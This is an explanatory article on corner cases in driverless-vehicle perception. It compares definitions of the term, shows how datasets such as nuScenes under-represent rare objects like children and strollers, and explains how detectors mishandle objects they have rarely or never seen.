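# Corner cases in autonomous vehicle perception: rare objects, hidden people and what datasets miss

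## What is a corner case in a driverless vehicle's perception?

A corner case is a rare or unusual situation that exposes a weakness in a system. Engineers have long used the term when testing electronics and software. In work on driverless vehicles, it mostly concerns perception, the part of the system that turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, which other parts use to steer and brake. Nearly all such perception now relies on machine learning. Engineers train a model on a large collection of recordings labeled by people, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The model tends to do well on whatever appears often in the recordings and less well on a bear in a residential street, cargo lying in the lane or a person who steps out from behind a trailer. In some of these situations, a mistake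 can kill someone.

Researchers agree far more readily on examples of corner cases than on a definition. For this reason, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, called detecting them an ill-defined problem. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) later surveyed the field in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* and still found no shared definition. The choice of definition affects decisions about which scenes to record, which tests a vehicle must pass, and whether an accident points to a gap in the data or to some other fault.

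### A truck, a pallet stack and a kneeling worker

Suppose an automated guided vehicle (AGV), a driverless truck that moves goods inside a plant, is driving down an aisle. A worker is kneeling to pick up a tool behind a stack of pallets at the edge of the truck's path. From the truck's position, the pallets hide the worker's legs and half of the torso. Occlusion occurs when one object partly blocks a sensor's view of another, as the pallets do here.

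The truck might carry several sensors. A camera records a grid of pixels with detailed colour and texture, but it doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points in space. Radar works similarly with radio waves, but at lower resolution. The camera and the lidar both capture the worker's head, one shoulder and an arm.

A model then has to recognize a person in that data. It has learned from a training set, a collection of recordings in which people have marked and named the objects. Suppose this set contains thousands of workers who stand or walk and only a handful who kneel. Suppose also that the model is a closed-set detector, which can only name objects from a fixed list of classes. It draws a box around each object it finds and assigns a class and a confidence score. If an object isn't on the list, the model either fails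 to report it or labels it as something that is.

Semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a class, has the same limit. The network that Bolte and colleagues used has 19 classes, including road, fence, vegetation, person, truck and bicycle. It scores every class at each pixel and picks the one with the highest score. No class covers other objects, so the network would have to label a pallet as a wall, a fence or whichever class scores highest. Bolte and colleagues note that such networks are often overconfident, so even a wrong label may have a high score.

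A detector produces a false negative when it misses a worker behind pallets, and a false positive when it mistakes a jacket on a crate for a worker. Rahmani and colleagues associate false positives with needless interventions that reduce comfort and disrupt traffic flow, and false negatives with abrupt reactions and safety-critical failures. Engineers can trade one error for the other by choosing the confidence score below which the vehicle ignores a detection. Lowering that threshold reduces the number of missed workers but increases the number of unnecessary stops.

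Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are right. If a test has four workers and the detector's four reports, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, it has found three of the four workers and recall is 75 percent. Average precision (AP) combines the two measures for one class. In its simplest form, it averages the precision reached at each correct report (here 1, 1 and 3/4) over all four workers, counting the missed worker as zero. This gives about 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. The common measure for segmentation is intersection over union, which is the number of correctly labelled pixels of a class divided by the total number of correct, missed and falsely labelled pixels. If a worker covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels 800 of them correctly, but also labels 200 pixels of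 floor as "person", the score is 800 divided by 1,200, or two thirds.

These measures are all averages over a test set, which is a serious drawback for corner cases. If ten of the 1,000 workers in a test set are kneeling half hidden behind something, a detector that misses all ten can still reach 99 percent recall.

### Edge cases and corner cases

In general engineering, an edge case lies at the extreme of a single operating condition, and a corner case lies where the extremes of several conditions meet. The words come from geometry, because if two conditions are the axes of a chart, their permitted ranges form a rectangle with edges and corners. The British Standards Institution (BSI) makes a similar distinction in its vocabulary for automated vehicles. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) describes a single rare but plausible parameter value within a scenario, and BSI's *Corner case* (2020) describes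 a rare but plausible combination of two or more values. For the truck, a hall that is almost dark would be an edge case. Ordinary light, an ordinary stack and a worker in an ordinary kneeling position might together make a corner case.

Sources differ on whether the individual values in a corner case must be unusual, or only their combination. The first version of BSI's corner-case entry, from January 2020, required each value to lie within the system's capabilities, but BSI's later edge-case entry describes a corner case as a combination of rare values. The safety engineer Phil Koopman has given both readings. Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) reproduces a passage from a paper he co-wrote, which describes combinations of normal parameters and gives the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A footnote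 in his more recent essay, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, instead describes two or more values that each reach an edge case at the same time. Rahmani and colleagues' survey gives a milder example than either, combining moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking.

The driving literature often uses "corner case" and "edge case" interchangeably, so Rahmani and colleagues explain the distinction and then review methods for both. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of people who test driving systems, defines corner cases as extreme or rare driving scenarios, then calls the same things edge-case scenarios. In almost 59 percent of the responses it analyses, respondents complained that the available corner cases lack diversity. One wanted a scenario in which a vehicle travelling at high speed in heavy fog at night suddenly meets a black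 animal, which would be a corner case under any definition. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, add "anomaly" as another synonym. Rahmani and colleagues resist that one, with some reason. A strange object far from the drivable area is an anomaly but poses the vehicle no difficulty, while high speed, poor visibility and a sharp bend are each ordinary but can combine into a corner case.

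The distinction is useful to a test engineer who can list the conditions as parameters. It is less useful for a learned model, because an image has no parameter called "kneeling" and nobody knows in advance which variations will make the model perform worse. Definitions made specifically for perception therefore don't start from a list of parameters.

### A relevant object that the system cannot predict

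In *What Does Really Count*, Breitenstein (2023) credits Bolte and colleagues with the first definition of a corner case for automated driving. They define it as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image is hard to predict, but it is not a corner case because it doesn't affect the driving. A pedestrian who behaves erratically is a corner case, unless the pedestrian is far from the vehicle and its future path.

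The group defined each condition so that a computer can check it. An object is relevant if segmentation assigns it to one of eight mobile classes: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle or bicycle. A location is relevant if it lies near the vehicle's expected path. To measure predictability, a second model generates the next video frame from the last few, and the system subtracts this prediction from the actual camera frame. A large difference at a person about to cross the vehicle's path gives a high corner-case score.

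The predictability condition assumes that a driving system will handle whatever it can predict. That assumption could fail for the kneeling worker. A person who kneels almost motionless looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a video model should predict those pixels rather well, and the score would stay low even if the detector never recognised a person in them. The score also depends on segmentation to identify the worker as a person, so a miss there leaves the worker out of the calculation. Bolte and colleagues noted a related problem with unknown objects, which their network would force into a known class. They left it to a future component that looks for anomalies in single frames.

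The restriction to mobile classes, a choice specific to that one study, also excludes cargo on the road. Other researchers who cite the same definition give such cargo as a standard example of a corner case.

### Five levels, and more sensors

Those other researchers belong to the same institute, at the Technical University of Braunschweig. In 2020 they proposed sorting corner cases into five levels by how hard they should be to detect in theory. A year later, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) added examples to the levels in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, with enough detail to serve almost as instructions for recording them. Their scheme covers only cameras. Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) extended it to lidar and radar in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*. Bogdoll, Guneshka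 and Zöllner (2022) reprint the extended scheme with its examples in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, though their own aim is to generate scenarios from a formal description.

| Level | What is unusual | Camera example (Breitenstein and colleagues) | Lidar or radar example (Heidecker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The raw sensor values | Dead pixels after the camera has fallen down | A broken mirror in the lidar; black cars that vanish from its point cloud |
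| Domain | The general look of the surroundings | A drive from continental Europe to Britain, where traffic keeps left | Snow or rain in radar data |
| Object | A thing the model does not know | A bear in a residential street | A dust cloud in a lidar scan |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A tree that a storm has thrown across the street | A sweeper that is cleaning the sidewalk |
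| Scenario | A course of events over time | A person who steps out from behind a construction trailer | A road user who breaks a traffic rule, over several scans and images |

The black cars show why the extension was needed. Dark paint reflects little laser light back to the sensor, so a car that is obvious in a photograph can leave a hole in the point cloud. Because other sensors have no exact equivalent of pixels, Heidecker and colleagues replaced the lowest level with a sensor layer, divided into hardware faults (the broken mirror) and physical effects (the black cars). Above it they put a content layer (the domain, object and scene levels) and a temporal layer (scenarios).

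They also added a method layer for failures that come from the model and its training data. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that the other layers describe the world or the sensors, while a method-layer case depends on what the particular system can do. Any vehicle could encounter a bear, for example, but an incomplete training set is a problem only for the developer who uses it.

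That dependence was in the scheme from the beginning. Breitenstein and colleagues divide the scenario level into risky scenarios (dangerous, but similar to something the model has met), novel ones (unfamiliar and harmless) and anomalous ones (unfamiliar and dangerous). They class joining a freeway as novel because the training data contained lane changes and turns but no freeway access. It would not be novel for a model trained on data that included freeway access. Even so, *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a test set for the planning side of driving systems, still uses the scheme's levels to introduce corner cases.

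### A definition from the training data

In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define corner cases solely in relation to a model's training set. They criticize older schemes for collecting examples based on what human drivers find difficult, without considering the data a given model had learned from.

Let x be what the sensor delivers, for instance an image, and let y be its correct label, for instance the class of every pixel. All the pairs of x and y in the training set form a distribution, in which some kinds of pair are common and others scarce or absent. Write P for probability under that distribution. A new pair is a corner case if and only if

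P(x, y) ≈ 0.

In words: judged by the training data, this input with this label should practically never occur. Machine-learning researchers call such data out-of-distribution.

Schmidt and colleagues distinguish two types. In a semantic corner case something new appears in one part of an otherwise familiar input. The label is close to impossible under the training data, and so is the affected part of the image, while the image as a whole remains ordinary:

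P(y) ≈ 0, P(x_part) ≈ 0, P(x_whole) > 0.

An aeroplane on the road would qualify for a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes that contains no aeroplanes. In a covariate corner case the whole input looks different but shows familiar things, such as the usual cars and pedestrians in fog:

P(x) ≈ 0, P(y) > 0.

Most of the older levels fit the division into covariate and semantic cases. Pixel and domain cases are covariate, and object cases are semantic. Scene cases are harder to classify. The paper's text counts them as semantic, but its comparison table gives them a full tick under covariate and a bracketed one under semantic. The group explains that a tree lying in the road acts like an unknown object for a model that has learned where trees belong, but is not a corner case for a model that doesn't use location.

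The formula is less exact than it looks. No two photographs are identical, so counting exact matches in the training set would give every new image a probability of zero. Separating strange images from merely new ones requires deciding which images resemble each other. In their experiments, Schmidt and colleagues do this by measuring density in the network's internal representation of the images. This is reasonable, but it means that whether an image counts as a corner case again depends on the network. The kneeling worker is also hard to classify. The group wants semantic cases to include unfamiliar variants of familiar categories, and a kneeling person is surely one. Yet the label "person" is common in the training set, so P(y) is far from zero, and on a strict reading the worker belongs to neither type. The general condition still covers the worker, because this image with this label is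 improbable even though the label is common.

### Where the definitions disagree

The clearest disagreement is over traffic jams. Breitenstein and colleagues classify a major rush-hour jam as a scene-level collective anomaly, meaning known objects in unusual numbers. Schmidt's group objects that BMW's and Daimler's Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under set conditions while a person stays ready to take over, operate only in traffic jams. For those systems, an empty road would be the anomaly. The objection seems right, and it applies beyond traffic jams, because "unusual" has no meaning without a stated basis for comparison.

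Koopman reaches a similar definition from safety practice. Anything under-represented in the training data is an edge case, however common it seems to people. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Yellow vests are very common in factories, so they would count as an edge case under a definition based on the training data but not under one based on rarity in the world.

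Schmidt and colleagues define corner cases relative to the training set, so, as they point out, a kind of case such as fog stops being a corner case once it is in the data. They regard this as a strength, since it means that developers can resolve corner cases by adding the right samples. But a model may still mishandle a case that is in its training data. Koopman warns that retraining on an edge case sometimes fails to fix it, and cites a press report from March 2026 about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. If the training set has plenty of pictures of buses with their stop signs out and the vehicle still drives past, the case is no longer a corner case under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, but it still endangers children. Under Koopman's own definition, by contrast, any mistake not caused by an equipment defect shows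 that the vehicle was under-trained on something, so no failure could ever count as evidence that the data had been sufficient.

The formula does not account for relevance. A hot-air balloon above the horizon or a sculpture behind a fence may have a probability near zero under the training data, but Bolte and colleagues would not count either as a corner case. A vehicle that raised an alarm at every improbable image would presumably stop often, so anyone who uses the data-based definition on the road also needs conditions like Bolte's.

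The hardest test is a person the sensor cannot register at all. Breitenstein and colleagues class the pedestrian behind the construction trailer as an anomalous scenario, because it is unknown and dangerous. In another of their examples, a wall still hides the pedestrian but the pedestrian's shadow is already on the street, and they place this case at the object level. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, class a pedestrian briefly hidden by passing traffic at an intersection as a risky scenario, which means a known one. These overlapping groups of authors thus put the same kind of danger under three headings.

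Schmidt and colleagues take the hidden pedestrian out of the corner-case scheme. An image of a street with parked cars and nobody in view is typical of training data, so its probability is high, and a detector that reports no pedestrian is correct about what the image shows. They call these observability cases and say that the vehicle has to get the missing information from earlier images or from prior knowledge, such as the rule that one drives slowly past parked cars because a child may run out. This is probably the most useful distinction in the paper, because it separates two problems with different remedies. More training images of kneeling workers can help a detector recognise a head and a shoulder above a pallet stack, but no number of them will help it find a worker whom the stack covers completely.

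Observability cases differ in whether the vehicle saw the person before they were hidden. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a sequence in which a pedestrian is in view before traffic passes in front of them. They propose keeping the pedestrian in the vehicle's description of the scene, with visibility set to false, until the person reappears. The vehicle needs only memory to do this. But if a worker was already behind the pallets when the truck turned into the aisle, the truck has no earlier sighting to remember and can only drive cautiously.

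These definitions serve different purposes, so none is best overall. The distinction between edge and corner cases helps test planners tell whether they have varied one condition at a time or several together. Bolte's three conditions suit an on-board warning function, which has to ignore most of what is strange, but they need an additional check for people who keep still. The levels are a good guide for recording, and Heidecker's version also shows which sensor might make up for another's failure, as when a camera registers the black car that the lidar misses. The definition by Schmidt and colleagues is the best for deciding what to add to a training set, provided that somebody then tests whether the addition worked. Using it, the owner of the truck would collect images of people kneeling, crouching and half covered by goods. To protect the worker whom the pallets hide entirely, the owner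 would have to slow the truck down or move the pallets.

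## Why do driving datasets contain so few rare events?

The public datasets that researchers use to train and compare perception models contain few kneeling, half-hidden workers. Such scenes are rare on the road, and rare cases can drop out at every step as a dataset's makers decide where to drive, which recordings to keep, which objects to label and which labels count towards a score.

A well-documented example is nuScenes, a dataset that nuTonomy (later Motional), a developer of self-driving taxis, recorded in Boston and Singapore and released in full in 2019. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded by two cars that each carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). In two frames from each second of recording, annotators drew a three-dimensional box around every object in one of 23 classes.

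### How far a car must drive to meet a rare event

Suppose an event has a small chance p of happening in any given kilometre. Over n kilometres a car should meet it np times on average. The chance of driving one kilometre without it is 1 − p, so the chance of driving all n without it is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly

e^(−np).

An event that happens once per 100,000 km has a probability of p = 0.00001 per km. The nuScenes scenes last 20,000 seconds in total, or about 5.6 hours. Caesar and colleagues give an average speed of 16 km/h for the longer recordings from which they cut the scenes, and at that speed 5.6 hours cover about 89 km. The expected number of such events is then 0.00089. A random sample of this length has a 99.9 percent chance of containing none, and it would take more than a thousand datasets of this size to yield one example on average.

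| Driving at 16 km/h | Distance | Expected count | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nuScenes scenes (5.6 hours) | 89 km | 0.0009 | 99.9% |
| The recordings they came from (15 hours) | 242 km | 0.0024 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 hours | 16,000 km | 0.16 | 85% |
| 6,250 hours | 100,000 km | 1 | 37% |
| 18,750 hours | 300,000 km | 3 | 5% |

BDD100K, one of the largest video collections in Caesar and colleagues' comparison of datasets, is roughly a thousand hours long, and even a collection of that size would probably not include the event. A single car driving day and night would take just over two years to cover the 300,000 km in the last row, and would record about three examples.

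Some events are much rarer than once per 100,000 km. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the fatal crash rate for human drivers as about one per 100 million miles, or 160 million km. A scene can also be very rare because it combines many conditions, whose probabilities multiply. If one worker in 1,000 is kneeling, one in 100 is half hidden and one in ten is in poor light, and these conditions are independent, then all three hold for one worker in a million.

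The calculation for nuScenes assumes a random sample, but the dataset was selected in two stages. Caesar and colleagues first picked 84 recordings by hand from a larger body of driving, then picked 1,000 scenes from them that they considered interesting, including ones with construction sites, jaywalkers, animals and ambulances. The dataset should therefore contain more of these than 89 km of ordinary driving would, though selection is limited to what had already been recorded. The scenes make up more than a third of the 15 hours they came from, so choosing among those hours could have made any rare thing at most 2.7 times as frequent. The earlier choice of recordings may have increased the frequency more. The 89 km estimate also uses the average speed over the full recordings, and since most of the chosen scenes come from intersections, the cars may have covered less distance in them.

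The formula also uses the same p for every kilometre, but real events cluster. A car could drive on public roads for years without passing anyone kneeling behind a pallet stack, while a truck in a busy warehouse might pass someone doing so every week. So p depends heavily on where and how people collect the data.

### Chosen streets and expert drivers

Caesar and colleagues planned their routes for variety, driving through urban, residential, industrial and green areas of two cities that differ in vegetation, vehicles and the side of the road people drive on. But they collected the data over only six months, and the weather they list is sun, rain and clouds, with no snow. Night scenes make up 11.6 percent of the labelled frames and rain 19.4 percent. The team counted a scene as rainy if there were drops on the windshield, whether or not rain was still falling. Gaps like these can cause failures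 that are hard to predict from the list of classes, such as the trouble with yellow clothing that Koopman's team found.

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by several members of the nuScenes team, reports that expert drivers drove the cars manually. This is sensible on a public road, but it probably affects what the cameras record. If a driver slows down early beside a row of parked vans, a possible near miss becomes an ordinary scene, and a model trained on the recording gets fewer examples of people at close range and at awkward angles.

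Researchers also discard data after the drive. Fong and colleagues removed a whole scene if they couldn't align its camera and lidar data well enough. For nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 labelled photographs, they removed some images that were too light or too dark. They also checked the 1,000 images in which pedestrians appeared largest and removed about 50 to protect the privacy of people close to the camera. Privacy is a good reason, but this removed about one in 20 of the images that show people at the closest range, where a missed detection leaves the least time to brake.

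A team can stage some of the scenes its dataset lacks, such as a pallet in a lane or a colleague kneeling beside a parked truck, but it can't send a child running in front of a moving car or arrange a collision with a person. A dummy can take the child's place, but it may not move or fall like a child. The events that matter most are the hardest to stage safely with real people. Liu and Feng argue, for example, that a driving system needs examples of both crashes and near misses to learn how its own actions change the risk.

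### A fixed list of names

For a detector to learn to recognize an object, someone has to label it in the recordings, and annotators can only use the classes on their list. Ordinary detector training treats anything without a bounding box as background. If the list has no entry for pallets, the detector is trained not to report any pallet in the recordings.

The number of object classes that datasets label varies widely. In Caesar and colleagues' comparison, Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs from around the world, has 152 classes, nuScenes has 23, the older German dataset KITTI has eight and the Waymo Open Dataset has four. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) counts only three each in KITTI and Waymo, all of them common. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that people constantly create and modify objects, so a dataset collected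 in 2017 and 2018, such as nuScenes, can't include those that appeared later.

Even a class on the list can cover very different objects or postures. Annotators of nuScenes used the single class "pushable_pullable" for shopping carts, dollies, luggage and trash cans. For people, they recorded one of three postures: moving, standing, or sitting or lying down. The last has 13,939 labels, about 6 percent of the total. There is no label for kneeling, so a developer who wanted to count the kneeling people in nuScenes would have to look through the images.

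*NuScenes Dataset*, a data card (a standard form describing a dataset), gives the number of boxes for each class. Scale AI, which labelled the recordings, publishes the same figures for cars and adults.

| Class | Labelled boxes | Share of all boxes | Class in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 42.30% | Car |
| Adult | 208,240 | 17.86% | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 0.79% | Pedestrian |
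| Debris | 3,016 | 0.26% | None |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.18% | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.09% | None |
| Ambulance | 49 | 0.004% | None |

The box counts on the data card add up to 1.17 million, but Caesar and colleagues report 1.4 million. The card probably leaves out the frames reserved for testing, which are 15 percent of all frames.

These are counts of boxes, and there are far fewer distinct objects. An object that stays in view for a whole scene receives about 40 boxes, so the 2,066 boxes for children could come from little more than 50 appearances, and the 49 for ambulances from two. The true numbers are probably higher because most objects pass out of view sooner. Still, a model learns far less from 40 boxes of one child on one sidewalk than from 40 different children. The ambulance count is this low even though ambulances were among the things Caesar and colleagues set out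 to find.

Researchers often summarise label counts with an imbalance factor, the number of labels in the most common class divided by the number in the rarest. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) report factors of 1,670 for nuScenes and 2,500 for Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset from 2021. Both are higher than the factors of 500 and 1,000 they give for two image collections that researchers use to study long-tailed data.

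However, the factor depends on the list of classes as well as on what is on the street. Caesar and colleagues give about 10,000 for nuScenes because they use all 23 classes, the rarest of which is the ambulance. Peri and colleagues use 18 classes, with ambulances and police cars combined as emergency vehicles. (The data card's counts would give about 1,250 for those 18 classes, so Peri and colleagues probably counted only the training data.) KITTI has a factor of just 36, but it has only eight classes. A dataset with so few classes can easily appear balanced because most rare objects have no class of their own and are left out of the calculation.

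### From 23 classes to ten

Most researchers who use nuScenes work with its detection benchmark, a standard test with a public ranking, which reduces the dataset's 23 classes to ten. Caesar and colleagues explain that some classes had only a handful of labels, so they merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 labels. The 49 ambulance boxes, for example, come from only a few vehicles, so a score based on them would mean very little.

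The benchmark keeps eight classes, such as car, truck and bicycle, unchanged. It merges two kinds of bus into "bus", and adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian". It excludes the other nine classes: animals, debris, strollers, wheelchairs, personal mobility devices, ambulances, police cars, bicycle racks and pushable or pullable objects. The size rule can't explain the exclusion of pushable or pullable objects, such as carts and dollies, because they have 24,605 boxes, more than twice as many as bicycles. They are also the excluded objects that a driverless truck in a warehouse would meet most often.

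Merging children into the pedestrian class is less drastic than ignoring them, since a detector still gets credit for finding a child as a pedestrian, and that label may be enough for emergency braking. But failures to detect children then have almost no effect on the score, because adults account for 94.6 percent of the boxes in the merged class and children for 0.9 percent. A detector that found every adult, construction worker and police officer but no children would reach 99 percent recall on pedestrians. Peri and colleagues note that adults dominate the pedestrian score, and argue that distinguishing children from adults also matters for planning, presumably because a child may behave differently.

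Developers who compete on a benchmark's ranking gain nothing from detecting classes it ignores, such as strollers, and may lose training time or accuracy on the ten classes that count. Peri and colleagues found that existing lidar-based detectors covered only common classes, even though labels for the others were available. The labels that a benchmark keeps can also favour objects in plain view. For example, the nuScenes team discarded boxes that contained no lidar or radar points.

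### What an average conceals

KITTI's ranking originally listed separate results for each class and for three levels of difficulty, with no overall figure. Fong and colleagues observe that most papers then compared only cars of medium difficulty, and so neglected rare classes and much of the dataset. The nuScenes team responded with a single main score that combines all ten benchmark classes. This made it harder to pick a flattering result, but readers have to open the detailed tables to see where a detector fails.

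Half of this main score is the mean average precision, which is the average of the AP for each class. The other half measures how accurately the detector describes the position, size, orientation, speed and state of the objects it finds. Every class has equal weight in the mean, so bicycles count as much as cars, although cars have 40 times as many boxes. This is much better than pooling all objects, because cars would then dominate the result.

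The mean across classes still hides poor results on the rare ones. Ma and colleagues have extended their study to detectors from 2026 and tested them on all 18 of the finer classes. One of these detectors, CCF, has an overall mean of 47.1. Its mean is 79.8 on the five most common classes, 56.2 on the seven in the middle and 9.2 on the six rarest, which include children and strollers. If CCF found nothing at all in those six classes, its overall mean would fall only to 44.0. A gap of about three points between two detectors could therefore mean that one of them cannot recognise children, strollers, debris or emergency vehicles at all.

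Rare objects get little attention in comparisons between datasets. Fong and colleagues compare 29 datasets from 2012 to 2025 by their sensors, tasks and main strengths. They list adverse weather as the main strength of three datasets, and wide geography or long range as the main strength of others. They don't list rare objects as the main strength of any, and they leave out class counts, which a developer choosing a dataset would have to find elsewhere.

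### Why a larger dataset stays mostly ordinary

Recording more data in the same way adds rare objects but does not increase their share of the dataset. If a team drove ten times as far in the same cities, with the same cars and the same habits, it could expect ten times as many children and ten times as many cars. To bring the 2,066 boxes for children in nuScenes up to the present number for adults, the team would need about 100 times as much data, and annotators would have to draw some 49 million boxes around cars. An event that happens once per 100,000 km would probably still be missing, because 100 times the nuScenes scenes is only 8,900 km.

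Adding more scenes to a selected dataset may bring even smaller returns. If the first 1,000 scenes are the most interesting ones in a body of recordings, the next 1,000 from the same recordings will be more ordinary. Many frames also add almost no new information. A car waiting at a red light for 20 seconds produces 240 nearly identical images from each nuScenes camera.

More data of the same kind still helps with detecting common objects. When Caesar and colleagues trained three detectors on increasing amounts of nuScenes data, one lidar-based detector matched a camera-based one with about as much data as KITTI contains, and clearly outperformed it with more. But they averaged performance over the ten benchmark classes, so the result is only weak evidence about rare objects such as strollers.

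Liu and Feng add that ordinary scenes get in the way during training as well. They call the problem the curse of rarity. A model learns in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the model's parameters (its gradient) and applies the average. Suppose that the gradients of ordinary scenes cancel out on average, so that everything the model still has to learn about safety comes from a small share ρ of critical scenes. An average over all scenes then points in the right direction in the long run, but so does an average in which the ordinary gradients are set to zero. The two differ in their random scatter, or variance. Under a further assumption, Liu and Feng prove that

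variance with all scenes ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with critical scenes only.

If one scene in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, so the model needs about a million times as many examples for an equally precise training step. With batches of 64 scenes, only about one step in 15,600 would include a critical scene. The other steps would update the model without teaching it anything about the critical case.

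The factor of a million is better as an illustration than as an estimate for perception. It assumes that ordinary scenes produce gradients about as large as critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But at that stage a detector still has to learn from ordinary scenes what a car looks like, so their gradients don't cancel out. Later they may well cancel, but they should also be smaller by then. The weaker result, that including the ordinary scenes never reduces the variance, doesn't depend on the assumption about size.

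This is an argument for selecting data rather than just collecting more of it, though Liu and Feng warn that the critical scenes are difficult to define. Crashes alone aren't enough, because near misses show what a successful response looks like. Even a recording of a crash may be uneventful until the last few seconds.

For nuImages, the nuScenes team drew on nearly 500 recordings instead of the original 80 or so, because labelling all or some of the 1.4 million nuScenes photographs would have been highly redundant. The team chose about three quarters of the images because an existing detector gave uncertain results on them, with special attention to rare classes, rain, snow and night. It picked the rest at random to keep the set representative. Fong and colleagues give the bicycle as an example of a rare class, though nuScenes has 11 times as many bounding boxes for bicycles as for strollers.

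## What does a detector do with an object it has rarely or never seen?

Suppose a dog runs into the road in front of a car whose camera-based detector has three classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist. The detector cannot output the label "dog" because nobody labelled dogs in its training set. The car's response depends on how the detector turns an image into a list of labelled bounding boxes.

### From an image to a list of boxes

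*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes two main detector designs. In a two-stage detector, one network proposes regions of the image that might contain an object of any kind, and a second stage scores each region against the list of classes and adjusts its box. A one-stage detector skips the proposals and predicts classes and boxes at every position in the image. In the two-stage design, the proposal network can miss the dog, so the second stage never scores it. The proposal network doesn't have to classify objects, but it also learned from labelled boxes, so it probably works best on regions that resemble cars and people.

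If the dog's region survives, the second stage gives it a raw score s for each class and one more for "background", which means no object. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities:

P(class) = e^(s for that class) / (sum of e^s over all classes, including background).

If a dog scores 0.2 for car, 1.0 for pedestrian, 0.5 for cyclist and 2.5 for background, the probabilities are 7, 15, 9 and 69 percent, and the detector discards the region. This is likely if unlabelled dogs appeared in the training images, because training treated them as background. From another angle, the same dog might score 2.0 for pedestrian and 1.0 for background. With the other scores unchanged, the detector would then classify it as a pedestrian with a probability of 57 percent. The four probabilities always add up to 100 percent, and none of them represents any other kind of solid object.

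Many 3D detectors instead give each class its own yes-or-no score. The dog can then score low on every class, but the result is much the same because the detector reports only objects that score above its confidence threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent, it reports the dog as a pedestrian, and with 60 percent it doesn't report the dog at all.

In the last step, the detector removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box where several overlap. This can hurt rare classes, whose scores tend to be lower. A stroller's box with a score of 0.3 may be removed because it overlaps an adult's box with a score of 0.8. Ma and colleagues avoid this by removing duplicates only within a class.

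### Missing, misnaming and misplacing

An object that drops out at any of these steps is missing from the list, and the car has no reason to brake for it. An object that stays on the list can still have the wrong name or box. For emergency braking, a wrong name is usually the least serious of these errors, since a car that mistakes a dog for a pedestrian, for example, will still brake.

Detecting an object but misjudging its position can be nearly as bad as missing it. A camera doesn't measure distance, so a detector that uses only images has to infer it, partly from the usual size of that kind of object. Ma and colleagues point out that this makes a nearby child easy to confuse with a distant adult. A child 1.1 m tall at 10 m has the same height in the image as a 1.75 m adult at about 16 m. If the detector takes the child for an adult, it may also place the child 6 m too far away. Unless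 later images corrected the error, a car travelling at 40 km/h that braked just hard enough to stop within 16 m would reach the child at about 24 km/h.

Sideways errors matter too, because a planner won't brake for something it places in the next lane. The usual scores are fairly tolerant of them. On nuScenes, a detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre, and AP is averaged over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Traffic lanes are often about 3.5 m wide, so a box in the neighbouring lane can count as correct at the 4 m limit.

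The name a detector gives an object matters more when other software uses that name to predict the object's path, as it did in the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, described at the end of this section.

### Why a few examples teach so little

A detector can fail on a rare class even when it has been trained to detect it. Peri and colleagues retrained CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector, on 18 nuScenes classes instead of the usual ten. Its AP was 82.4 for cars and 81.2 for adults, but only 0.1 for both children and strollers.

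Detectors give rare classes low scores partly because they see few examples of them in training. The nuScenes labels contain about 460 car boxes for every stroller box. Training raises the network's stroller score at the few locations that contain a stroller and lowers it almost everywhere else, since a low score is correct at nearly every location.

The network can also overfit, learning the particular examples rather than the class. If most stroller boxes show the same few strollers, a network with enough parameters can do well in training by memorising their shapes, then fail on a different stroller. CenterPoint has a separate multi-layer output branch for each group of similar classes. Peri and colleagues found that giving every class its own such branch easily led to overfitting on the rare ones. They let all classes share one branch instead, with only a single simple layer for each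 class. This raised AP for strollers to 4.3 but left children at 0.1. They then trained the detector to give each object broader labels as well, so that a child also counted as a pedestrian and as an object. Rare classes could then benefit from what the network learned from common ones. AP for strollers rose to 8.7, but children stayed at 0.1.

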